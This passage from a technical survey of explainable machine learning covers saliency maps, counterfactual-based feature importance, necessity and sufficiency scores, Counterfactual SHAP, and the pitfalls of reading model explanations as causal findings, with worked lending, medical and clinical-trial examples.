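Whether the explanation highlights a word or a sentence also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a language model a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points across three models. Naming the most influential word changed it by about one point at most. The passage itself was never altered, so these results don't show that highlighting a sentence helps predict the effect of editing it.

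### Which question a map answers

Part of the difficulty is that "saliency map" covers answers to several questions. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) notes that different methods can assign completely different scores for the same model, and asks what the scores mean. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort the possible questions along two lines. A question may concern a prediction by itself or in contrast to an alternative, and it may concern a narrow class or a broad group:

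| | Prediction by itself | In contrast to an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow class | Why a husky? | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? |
| Broad group | Why a dog? | Why a dog and not a cat? |

Some cases are also mixed, such as why the image shows a husky and not some other dog. Fur texture might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog. A reader who doesn't know which question the map was made to answer could therefore predict the wrong change.

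Elisha and colleagues propose a separate test for each type of question. For a contrast between two classes, they black out the brightest pixels in steps, from 10% to 90%, and track the difference between the two classes' probabilities. They compared several methods on four networks, adapting the maps to each question. Scores were higher for broad groups than for narrow classes, which they take as evidence that group questions are easier to explain. That conclusion is doubtful because the tests average different quantities, but the scores can still be used to compare methods on the same question.

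This scheme has no question about what would happen if an object became something else. The closest is "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" A good answer to that question would show where the evidence for the husky is, but not how much the fur would have to change before the model's answer changed.

### Changing a property step by step

Image-editing models can answer that question by changing one property and leaving the rest of the picture largely alone. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses edited portraits to ask whether a classifier would still label a person as young if a stated attribute were different. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, make such changes gradually. For a photograph of a light-furred dog, they produce a series of versions with darker and darker fur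 and record the classifier's output on each. Their score is the average steepness of the resulting curve:

$$E\bigl[|\nabla_X F|\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\bigl|\nabla_x F(I_x)\bigr|$$

Here $X$ is the set of steps, $I_x$ is the image at step $x$ and $F$ is the classifier's output. The slopes now measure how the output changes with a property that a person can name, and they cover the whole change instead of one point. Since random fluctuations can also make a curve steep, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the steps 10,000 times and check whether the real order gives an unusually high score.

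The full curve can show effects that a single slope would miss. Penzel and Denzler rotated a toy elephant on a turntable and measured how well the image model CLIP matched the pictures to the correct description. The match was best when the elephant stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera, so the score rose and fell repeatedly during one turn.

They also trained three classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on data in which all the cats were dark and all the dogs light, and one with the colours reversed. Darkening the fur of one light-furred dog gave similar scores for all three (0.0099, 0.0109 and 0.0110), but the predicted class changed only for the two biased classifiers. This difference is clear from the curves but not from their average steepness.

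Penzel and Denzler then compared their score with six saliency methods at identifying when an edit would change a classifier's output. For the two biased classifiers, their score was right 84% and 82% of the time, and the saliency methods 57% to 68%. For classifiers of skin lesions, their score was right 93% to 96% of the time, and the saliency methods 73% to 80%. The comparison favours their score, because it uses the classifier's actual outputs on the edited images and so measures the effect instead of predicting it. The saliency methods also used the edited images, since Penzel and Denzler compared the maps from before and after the edit. The results therefore support querying the model directly, but they don't show how well a reader could predict the effect from the original map alone.

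Gradual editing depends on the editing model, which may change more than the intended property. A person can inspect the edited images and discard the failures, which is harder to do with the slopes behind a saliency map. The user must also choose which property to edit in advance. Saliency maps can help with that choice, as they did in Amidar with the displayed score, which few people would have thought to check.

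## Counterfactual examples turned into importance scores

Gradual editing tests one property that a person has chosen in advance. A counterfactual search can change any feature, so its results might show which features matter without anyone choosing them first. If a program finds many counterfactual examples for one input, a user can count how often each feature changes and rank the features by those counts. The loan applicant had the reverse problem of needing to work out what to change from importance scores.

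### Counting changes

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define the score of feature $j$ as the share of $n$ counterfactual examples in which its value differs from the original:

$$\Psi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[x^{(k)}_j\neq x_j\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

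Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant 30 points below the pass mark. Each extra £1,000 of income adds one point, each £1,000 less debt adds one point, and a permanent job adds 30. The search changes income and debt in steps of £10,000. Its distance measure counts an income step as 1.0, a debt step as 1.1 and a change of job as 3.0. These are the four nearest counterfactual examples:

| Change | Distance |
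|---|---|
| £30,000 more income | 3.0 |
| Permanent job | 3.0 |
| £20,000 more income and £10,000 less debt | 3.1 |
| £10,000 more income and £20,000 less debt | 3.2 |

Three of the four counterfactual examples change income, two change debt and one changes the job, so the scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The job scores lowest even though changing it alone is enough to get the loan. It appears only once because there is only one way to change it, while income can combine with debt in several ways.

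If the user now forbids changes of job, the search replaces that example with the next nearest, which is £30,000 less debt at a distance of 3.3. If the user instead allows changes of job but counts an income step as 1.3, the example that changes only income drops out and the same debt example takes its place:

| Search | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No change of job | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
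| Income step counts as 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The model is the same in all three rows. With Wachter and colleagues' distance measure, the ranking can also change even if the settings stay the same, because the measure depends on how widely each feature varies in the data.

*FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) presents this flexibility as an advantage because users can restrict the search to changes that people could make. That makes sense for choosing where to intervene, but not for auditing a model. In the paper's model of traffic-accident severity, the search was not allowed to change a driver's age or sex, so those features could not score above zero, however much the model depended on them.

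One study used DiCE, a program that searches for a varied set of counterfactual examples, to generate ten examples for each of 200 severe accidents. The features with the highest importance scores were driving experience (0.34), cause of accident (0.33) and type of junction (0.29). SHAP gave the same top three in the opposite order. DiCE's version of the score ignores the size of a change, so a rise in income of £100 counts as much as one of £30,000. Keshtmand and colleagues let the user set a minimum size of change.

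### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues justify the frequency score with the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event. Here the event is the model's decision, and the possible causes are the feature values. Their example is a model that outputs 1 if $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3\ge 0.5$. Suppose all three features equal 1, so the weighted sum is 0.6.

- An actual cause is a value that makes the difference for some setting of the other features. All three values qualify. For example, if $x_3$ were 0, the total would be 0.5 with $x_2=1$ and 0.4 with $x_2=0$.
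- A but-for cause, or necessary feature value, makes the difference while the other features keep their present values. Only $x_1=1$ qualifies, because changing it lowers the total to 0.2, while changing either of the others leaves 0.5.
- A sufficient feature value guarantees the decision whatever the other features do. None of the three qualifies, since even $x_1=1$ contributes only 0.4.

Few values in a realistic model are strictly necessary or sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues use probabilities. For a feature with value $a$ and a decision $y^*$, they define

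$$\alpha=\Pr(\text{changing only } x_j \text{ changes } y^*),\qquad \beta=\Pr(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a)$$

The first probability covers the possible new values of $x_j$, and the second covers the possible values of the other features while $x_j$ stays at $a$. To estimate them, they request $n$ counterfactual examples for each of $N$ inputs and count the distinct ones that the search finds:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{C_{\text{only }j}}{nN},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{C_{\text{all}}-C_{\text{all but }j}}{nN}$$

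The subscript on each count $C$ shows which features the search may change. If changing $x_j$ alone often produces a different decision, the value of $x_j$ is necessary. If the search finds far fewer counterfactual examples when $x_j$ is fixed, the value is sufficient.

Both estimates can be much lower than the probabilities they stand for. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so if the user requests eight examples per input, its estimated necessity cannot exceed 1/8, even if flipping it always changes the decision. The sufficiency estimate can be too low because it comes from a search for exceptions. If a value preserves the decision in 99 of 100 settings of the other features, $\beta$ is 0.99, but a search for one example may well find the single exception, making the estimate 0.

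### Testing the top features of LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and colleagues used these estimates to test the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for each of 200 test cases. They trained neural networks on three data sets: Adult-Income (whether a person in the 1994 US census earned over $50,000), LendingClub (whether a borrower repaid a loan) and German-Credit (whether a person is a good credit risk). They searched for between one and eight counterfactual examples per case, with DiCE and with their own implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method.

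| Data set | Features | Necessity of each top feature | Sufficiency of each top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 8 | Mostly low | Near 0 |
| LendingClub | 8 | Near 100% for LIME's first choice if the search needs only one example, falling quickly with more | Below 20% with DiCE |
| German-Credit | 20 | Never above 50%, often below 30% | Near 0 |

LendingClub differs because one feature, the loan grade, dominates. The company gives each loan one of seven grades, based partly on the borrower's credit score. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Part of the fall in the grade's necessity comes from the measure itself, because each loan has only six other possible grades, so changing the grade alone cannot produce eight distinct examples.

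The German-Credit result is more informative because it holds even when the search needs only one example. Someone who changed only the top-ranked feature would usually fail to change the decision. Changing the features outside the top three almost always succeeded, but this compares 17 features with one. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. The only exception in these three data sets was LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, which was usually education.

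The sufficiency results are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP. With 7 or 19 other features free to take any value, a search can probably overturn the decision whichever feature is fixed. A failed search also counts as sufficiency. On LendingClub, the top features looked more sufficient under Wachter and colleagues' method because it often could not find several distinct examples.

Mothilal and colleagues also compared frequency scores with LIME and SHAP. On German-Credit, DiCE's scores had a correlation below 0.25 with either method, and the correlation sometimes became negative when they requested more examples. In 98% of cases, the two features DiCE changed most often were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. Scores from Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual search agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with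 DiCE. The choice of search can therefore matter more than whether the scores come from counterfactual examples.

The differences were larger for a network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 222 features: 13 from triage, 9 demographic details and 200 yes-or-no entries for the patient's complaints. DiCE's frequency scores ranked the triage features first, LIME the complaints and SHAP the demographic details. An auditor who saw only LIME's ranking might conclude that the model makes little use of race or gender, but the other two rankings would raise concerns about fairness.

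The necessity test found a fault in LIME's ranking here. Changing the feature LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactual examples as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about 26% of cases, this third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of how urgent the patient's condition is.

### Which inputs each method queried

Methods can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong about the model, because they may use different perturbation sets, meaning the inputs on which they query the model. LIME samples altered copies near the input, SHAP combines the input with reference data, and a counterfactual search looks for inputs on the other side of the decision boundary. By the no-free-lunch theorem, an explanation that is accurate on one of these sets may be inaccurate on another.

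Mothilal and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The model outputs 1 if $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge0.5$, both features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 1):

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median as the only reference | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training data as references | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Frequency of change, DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Frequency of change, Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.0 | 0.975 |

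With both medians at 0.5, keeping only $x_1=1$ gives a total of $0.45+0.05=0.5$, which just passes. Keeping only $x_2=1$ gives 0.325, which fails, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. If the median of $x_2$ in the reference data were 0.49, the first total would be 0.499 and would also fail. This shift of 0.01 would change the scores from 1 and 0 to one half each.

The frequency scores imply that DiCE changed both features in at least 94% of its examples, although changing either one alone can reverse the decision. The scores are also almost equal, so they don't match the necessity they are supposed to reflect. The decision changes if $x_1$ falls below 0.89 or $x_2$ falls below 0.5, so $\alpha$ is 0.89 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

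The choice of reference data probably explains part of the hospital result too. Mothilal and colleagues gave SHAP only the median patient as a reference, to make it run faster. If fewer than half of patients have a complaint, its median is 0. Every patient without that complaint then matches the reference on that feature and gets a SHAP value of exactly zero for it, even if having the complaint would change the prediction. A counterfactual search can detect that change because it can switch the complaint on.

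Importance scores also depend on the reference input in simpler models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes the model $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give each feature a score of one half, but with (1, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1). *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs of SHAP can also differ if each draws a new sample of reference data. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that several counterfactual examples can lie at similar distances from the input and change different features, so users should check whether a result holds when the search program or its settings change.

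### Counterfactual examples as reference data

Giving SHAP the counterfactual examples as its reference data is one way to make the inputs match. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) calls this Counterfactual SHAP. The score then compares a refused applicant with similar people whom the model would approve, instead of with the average applicant.

For the applicant who was 30 points short, we can treat the shortfall as the output and average each feature's contribution over the four original counterfactual examples. The income changes contribute 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, which average 15. Debt and job each average 7.5, so the three averages add up to the shortfall. Unlike the frequency score, these values reflect how many points each change contributes, and job now ties with debt. They still depend on the search, because forbidding job changes would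 make them 15 for income, 15 for debt and 0 for job.

SHAP values don't show which way to move a feature, so Albini and colleagues add a direction:

$$\tau_i=\operatorname{sign}\bigl(E_{x'\in C(x)}[x'_i]-x_i\bigr)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of counterfactual examples for $x$. An applicant who earns less than the average counterfactual example is advised to earn more.

They tested whether the scores would help people change a decision by simulating applicants. Each simulated applicant changes only the $k$ features with the largest positive SHAP values, moving each in the stated direction until the decision changes. The applicant divides the change among those features either in proportion to their SHAP values or in random proportions. They measured the total distance moved, in percentiles of the training data, and treated a shorter distance as the sign of a better explanation.

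The models were ensembles of decision trees trained on HELOC, Lending Club loans and wine quality. For each refused case, the reference data were the $K$ nearest real cases with the other prediction. The table compares Counterfactual SHAP with the toughest alternative, SHAP with references drawn from all cases that received the other prediction. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP was cheaper minus the percentage in which it was more expensive:

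| Data set | Features changed ($k$) | $K=1$ | $K=100$ | $K=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1 | −8.6 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| HELOC | 3 | −18.1 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| HELOC | 5 | −31.7 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Lending Club | 1 | −28.0 | −7.8 | −1.2 |
| Lending Club | 3 | −5.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Lending Club | 5 | 8.0 | 17.1 | 7.7 |
| Wine quality | 1 | −0.4 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| Wine quality | 3 | 8.2 | 15.2 | −26.6 |
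| Wine quality | 5 | 8.5 | 9.7 | −37.0 |

With 100 neighbours and several features to change, Counterfactual SHAP did better on all three data sets. It did worse on both credit data sets when the applicant changed only one feature, which is a problem if the goal is to find the single best feature to change. A single neighbour was usually a poor reference, and using 1,000 neighbours made the comparison less specific to the applicant.

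These gains may not come entirely from the reference data, because some could come from better directions rather than better scores. Counterfactual SHAP had directions tailored to each case, while the alternatives used one direction per feature for everyone, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. Albini and colleagues also do not claim to know how real applicants would behave.

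The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not directly apply to Counterfactual SHAP, because it covers only methods that are linear as the theorem defines it. Counterfactual SHAP is not linear in this sense because its reference data depend on the whole model, so changing the model's function for one feature can alter another feature's attribution. The method may still fail even though this theorem doesn't prove that it does.

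Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues more generally that the person asking for an explanation should choose the reference data. For example, someone might want to know why their credit score was average rather than good, or compare themselves only with people of a similar age and income.

### When the two kinds of score agree

Frequency scores and Counterfactual SHAP can now use exactly the same counterfactual examples, but they may still disagree. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that they agree after three adjustments:

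- SHAP uses the decision, 0 or 1, instead of the model's continuous output.
- Each counterfactual example shares a total score of 1 equally among the features it changes, so a feature gets $1/c$ if $c$ features change.
- Every counterfactual example is maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any of its changed features, alone or together, brings back the original decision.

To prove this, we start with one maximally sparse counterfactual example and restore the original feature values one at a time. The original decision returns as soon as we restore the first changed feature, and restoring the rest has no effect. Each of the $c$ changed features comes first in the same share of orders, so each has a SHAP value of $1/c$. Averaging these values over the examples gives the adjusted frequency score.

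The four examples for the loan applicant are maximally sparse, since undoing any part of a change leaves the applicant short of 30 points. Both methods give income 0.5, debt 0.25 and job 0.25. However, sharing the score equally removes the difference between the earlier strict and lenient lenders. The plain frequencies are 1 for each problem at the strict lender and 0.5 at the lenient one, if the search returns both single fixes. After the adjustment, they are 0.5 at both.

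Without sparsity, the two scores can be far apart. Albini and colleagues use a decision that is 1 if $x_1$ holds together with either $x_2$ or both $x_3$ and $x_4$. All the features start at 1, and a counterfactual example sets the first five to 0:

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the decision | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Adjusted frequency | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

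The model never uses $x_5$, but the frequency score gives it the same importance as $x_1$. Three smaller sets of changes are maximally sparse here: $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ with $x_3$, and $x_2$ with $x_4$. (The paper lists two other sets, which do not meet its own definition.) With these three examples, both methods give $x_1$ to $x_5$ scores of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. These scores also differ from the original SHAP result, because the methods now compare the input with different counterfactual examples.

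Experiments on HELOC, Lending Club and Adult-Income show that unnecessary changes are a practical problem. Albini and colleagues again used the nearest real cases with the other prediction, then removed the unnecessary changes and compared the rankings before and after. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.03 and 0.77 for frequency scores and between 0.43 and 0.84 for Counterfactual SHAP. Real people differ in many ways that the model may ignore, and a frequency score counts all these differences. Sharing the score equally barely changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

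Removing needless changes from a counterfactual example can make it less realistic, since it no longer matches a real person. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You and Bian, 2024) uses Shapley scores to decide which changes to keep, so attribution improves the counterfactual examples there rather than being derived from them.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, deal with needless changes differently, by also collecting altered inputs that failed to change the decision. They estimate how each feature's values are distributed among the successes, $p$, and among the failures, $q$, and score the feature by how little the two distributions overlap:

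$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

A feature that changes as much in failed attempts as in successful ones scores near zero, while a plain frequency would count all its changes. In tests on diabetes and heart-disease data, the method did better than DiCE's frequency scores on standard measures of faithfulness. But its scores varied more between runs, even with 50 successes and 50 failures in each.

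### Necessity and sufficiency for sets of features

All these scores give one number to each feature, so they cannot fully describe features that act together. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, score sets of features instead. For a condition $c$, such as "income and job keep their present values", they define

$$PS=\Pr(\text{decision}\mid c),\qquad PN=\Pr(c\mid\text{decision})$$

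where the probabilities cover a range of inputs that the user chooses. Their program finds the smallest sets whose probability of sufficiency exceeds a threshold. It would distinguish the strict lender from the lenient one, because the smallest set of changes that secures approval contains both problems at the first and either one at the second.

They also show that SHAP's subset value $v(S)$ is a probability of sufficiency when the output is a yes-or-no decision. A SHAP value is therefore the average amount by which adding a feature to a set increases that set's sufficiency. In tests on German-Credit and spam emails, their best set of each size from one to nine was more sufficient than SHAP's top features. This is expected because their program, unlike SHAP, searches for sufficient sets. The program has to check every subset, so they first reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the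 sender and the subject line.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also scores sets, but uses average outputs to do so. A set is sufficient if keeping only its values gives nearly the original output, and necessary if hiding its values brings the output close to the average. The method combines the two requirements with a weight that the user can vary.

This means that "necessary" now has at least three meanings. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a permanent job or a high income, and all four combinations are equally common. An approved applicant has a permanent job and a low income. By every definition the job is sufficient, but the answers on necessity differ:

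| Definition | Is the job necessary? |
|---|---|
| Mothilal and colleagues: changing only the job changes the decision | Yes |
| Watson and colleagues: share of approved applicants with a permanent job | 2/3 |
| *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*: hiding the job returns the output to the average | No, it gives 0.5 and the average is 0.75 |

An applicant who wants to know whether it is safe to leave the job needs the first answer. A report that calls a feature necessary should therefore state which definition of "necessary" it uses and what range of inputs it considers.

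Two papers from 2026 extend these ideas to other kinds of explanation. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* scores whole regions of inputs to describe when and only when a model behaves in a certain way. *Necessary or Sufficient?* tests language models that name three features behind each decision, and ranks those features once by measured necessity and once by measured sufficiency. Across models, the average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 in a task about recommending advisors, and from 0.38 to 0.87 in one about monitoring prompts. Correlations over only three features are coarse, and the averages leave out responses in which all three features tied. Even so, ranking by necessity was a poor substitute for ranking by sufficiency in the first task, and only sometimes a good one in the second.

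## Explanations of a model read as findings about the world

The applicants, regulators and auditors in earlier sections wanted to know about a model. Researchers who use machine learning often care more about whatever the model predicts. A marketing researcher might train a model to predict which customers will leave, compute SHAP values, and report that late deliveries drive customers away. The SHAP values describe the model's predictions, but the report is about customers. Getting from one to the other takes three steps:

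| Step | Claim it leads to | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From explanation to model | The model predicts more departures when deliveries are late | An explainer that measures effects in the model |
| From model to data | Customers with late deliveries leave more often than otherwise similar customers | A model that has learned the true relation |
| From association to cause | Punctual deliveries would keep customers | No confounding, meaning that nothing left out of the analysis affects both deliveries and departures |

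Earlier sections dealt with the step from explanation to model. Even a perfect explanation method cannot justify the other two steps, because they depend on what the model learned and how the data arose.

### A survey of business research

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, counted how often business researchers go from claims about a model to claims about the data without saying so. A revised version covers papers up to January 2026. They searched for papers that mention SHAP or LIME, found over a thousand, and screened them until they had 150 that made real use of either method. A separate search of leading journals gave 56 papers, which brought the sample to 181 after duplicates were removed. Of these, 94% used SHAP.

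They classed 42.5% of these papers as misusing the explanations. A typical misuse was claiming that a feature increases customer departures when the analysis showed only that it increases the predicted probability of departure. The rate in leading journals was 16.1%, which implies a rate of about 54% in the rest of the sample.

The survey counted even papers with no claim stronger than that a feature "is associated with" the real outcome, if they also based practical advice on the explanations and gave no warning about their limits. The figure therefore doesn't show how many researchers claimed a cause. The exact percentage is also a little uncertain, because human reviewers and a language model labelled the papers, and the published criteria require a severity score of 4 on a scale that ends at 3.

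### Simulations with a known truth

A claim about the data can be true even if the argument for it is weak. To find out how often such claims would be wrong, Ragodos and colleagues created synthetic data for which they knew the true relation.

Their first example concerns who downloads an app. The true formula is a weighted sum of ten standardised features plus random noise. Privacy concern has the largest weight (−2.0), followed by technical skill (1.2) and peer influence (0.8). They trained a model made of decision trees, which was right about 72% of the time on new cases. Peer influence had the largest average absolute SHAP value. A likely reason is that they had calculated privacy concern from technical skill. The two features therefore rise together but push the outcome in opposite directions, so a model can understate both effects and lose little accuracy.

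The main test used 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each, with 10, 20 or 30 features. The true formulas contained up to ten squared terms and up to ten interactions. For each data set, Ragodos and colleagues chose the most accurate model from several types and compared its explanations with the true formula $G$ in two ways.

The first measure was direction. They changed feature $j$ by an amount $\delta$, left the other features alone, and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome:

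$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl[\phi_j(x+\delta e_j)-\phi_j(x)\bigr]=\operatorname{sign}\bigl[G(x+\delta e_j)-G(x)\bigr]$$

Here $e_j$ indicates that only feature $j$ changes. The score is the share of cases where the signs agree, with an allowance for features that have almost no true effect. This is a generous way to read SHAP values, because in a linear model the difference between two SHAP values of the same feature equals the slope times $\delta$.

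For the second measure, strength, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, once for the trained model and once for the true formula, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. Because both rankings come from SHAP, the correlation shows whether the model resembles the true formula, but it doesn't show whether SHAP measures importance usefully. They tested LIME the same way, using its weights.

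Average scores were high, and SHAP did better than LIME. Even for LIME, the average direction score was at least 0.9 unless the change in the feature was very large. But on the worst data sets, the rank correlation for SHAP fell to about 0.5. The direction score for LIME also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. A researcher with real data would not know whether their data set was one of these.

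This is partly due to the design, because in a third of the data sets one feature was an exact copy of another. If the true weights of the two copies are 0.9 and −0.2, a model with weights of 0.35 and 0.35 makes the same predictions, so no amount of data could reveal the true weights. Exact copies are rare in practice, but near copies are common and cause a milder form of the same problem.

### Accurate models that disagree

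Ragodos and colleagues trained models of different accuracy on each data set and found that higher accuracy helps when interpreting a model. Each extra five percentage points of accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score.

High accuracy was still not enough, because several models can predict equally well while using the features differently. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Ragodos and colleagues compared the ten best models for each data set, all within three percentage points in accuracy. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Such large disagreements were unusual. On average, a feature's rank varied across the ten models by about a tenth of the number of features.

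They tried several remedies, and none removed the bad cases. Giving SHAP 2,000 reference cases instead of 500 made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because more reference cases only make its description of the same model more precise. They also averaged explanations over the ten models, which improved SHAP's direction scores according to the main text but significantly lowered them according to the appendix. The main text and appendix also conflict in this way about averaging LIME's explanations over repeated runs.

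Disagreement between models was more useful as a warning. For each data set, Ragodos and colleagues measured how similar the ten models' predictions were and how similar their feature rankings were. They then calculated how well each kind of agreement predicted the accuracy of the explanations:

| Agreement between models in | SHAP, direction | SHAP, ranking | LIME, direction | LIME, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
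| Feature rankings | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

These correlations suggest an easy check. A researcher who wants to report which features matter most can train several good models and compare their rankings. If the rankings differ, the data do not determine which features matter most. The check is much less informative about whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome.

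### From association to cause

Models can also agree with one another, and with the data, when the causal conclusion is wrong. Suppose half the patients with a disease are severely ill, but their records do not say which ones. Doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The drug lowers everyone's risk of death by five percentage points:

| | Risk of death with the drug | Risk of death without it |
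|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 5% | 10% |
| Severe cases | 45% | 50% |
| All patients | 37% | 18% |

The bottom row reflects who gets the drug. Among treated patients the risk is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 5 = 37%, and among untreated patients it is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18%. A model whose only input is whether a patient had the drug can at best predict these two risks. Its average prediction is 27.5%, so the drug has a SHAP value of +9.5 points for a treated patient.

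The SHAP value accurately describes the model, and the model correctly predicts more deaths among treated patients, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the drug is dangerous. Collecting more data or comparing several models would not correct the mistake, because every accurate model would show the same association between treatment and death.

If the records included severity, a model could learn the separate risks for mild and severe cases. The drug's SHAP value for a treated patient would then be −2.5 points, which has the right sign. But adding features can also hide an effect. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, and the model's inputs include blood pressure after treatment, its predictions may hardly depend on the drug input. The drug's SHAP value could then be close to zero even though the drug saves lives.

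SHAP's developers, Lundberg and Lee, acknowledge this gap in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, which they co-wrote. The first section cites the paper's warning that marginal replacement is not an experiment on the world.

Oh and Jin (2026) raise a more general objection in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't justify a claim about how the world works. Testing the predictions shows that the model gets the outcomes right, and testing the explanation shows that it matches the model. They point out that neither test shows that the model reaches its outcomes in the way the world does. The two copied features above are a simple example, since a model can predict perfectly with the wrong weights.

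*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic. It compares explanations to the idealised models that scientists routinely use, which leave things out and still improve understanding. It argues that an explanation can give insight if researchers have validated it and know where it departs from the truth. This is much easier to do for claims about the model than for claims about the world. Researchers can query a model as often as they like to find where an explanation fails, but they need an experiment or other outside evidence to find where the model departs from the world.

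The two positions are close in practice, because Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses for other evidence to confirm. Ragodos and colleagues also recommend using them this way and cite research that did. Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for causal questions. Causal forests also rely on assumptions about confounding, but those assumptions are explicit.

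### Shapley averages in cancer trials

The cancer-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise applied Shapley values directly to patient data, without a predictive model to explain. In that study, published in *Nature* in 2021, Liu and colleagues asked whether trials of lung-cancer drugs exclude patients unnecessarily. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, eight in ten patients with advanced disease did not qualify for these trials.

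Their software, Trial Pathfinder, imitates a trial using the health records of patients who received the treatments in ordinary care. It applies a set of eligibility criteria, such as limits on laboratory results, and calculates the hazard ratio for the patients who remain. This ratio is the rate of death under the new treatment divided by the rate under the alternative, so a value below 1 favours the new treatment. As *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains, the Shapley value of a criterion is the average change in the hazard ratio when it is added to a set of other criteria. SHAP values are calculated with the same formula, but with features in place of criteria and the model's output in place of the hazard ratio.

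Liu and colleagues wrote that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a passage that Bilodeau and colleagues quote. But an average can be zero because opposite effects cancel. Suppose a trial has two criteria, a kidney test and a heart check:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Kidney test only | 0.86 |
| Heart check only | 0.80 |
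| Both | 0.74 |

The kidney test raises the ratio by 0.06 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.06 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The heart check changes nothing when it comes first and lowers the ratio by 0.12 when it comes second, so its value is −0.06. The original method keeps only criteria with negative values, so it would drop the kidney test. Dropping it would raise the ratio from 0.74 to 0.80 and make the treatment look less effective.

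Researchers can directly calculate the effect of dropping one criterion. Siranosian (2022) notes in *A conversation with James Zou, PhD, Assistant Professor of Biomedical Data Science* that the software can find the hazard ratio for groups of patients defined by different criteria. One such group is defined by every criterion except the one in question. For a trial with 18 criteria, measuring the effect of dropping each one takes 19 hazard ratios, one for the full list and one for each omission. An exact Shapley calculation needs the hazard ratio for all 262,144 subsets of the criteria.

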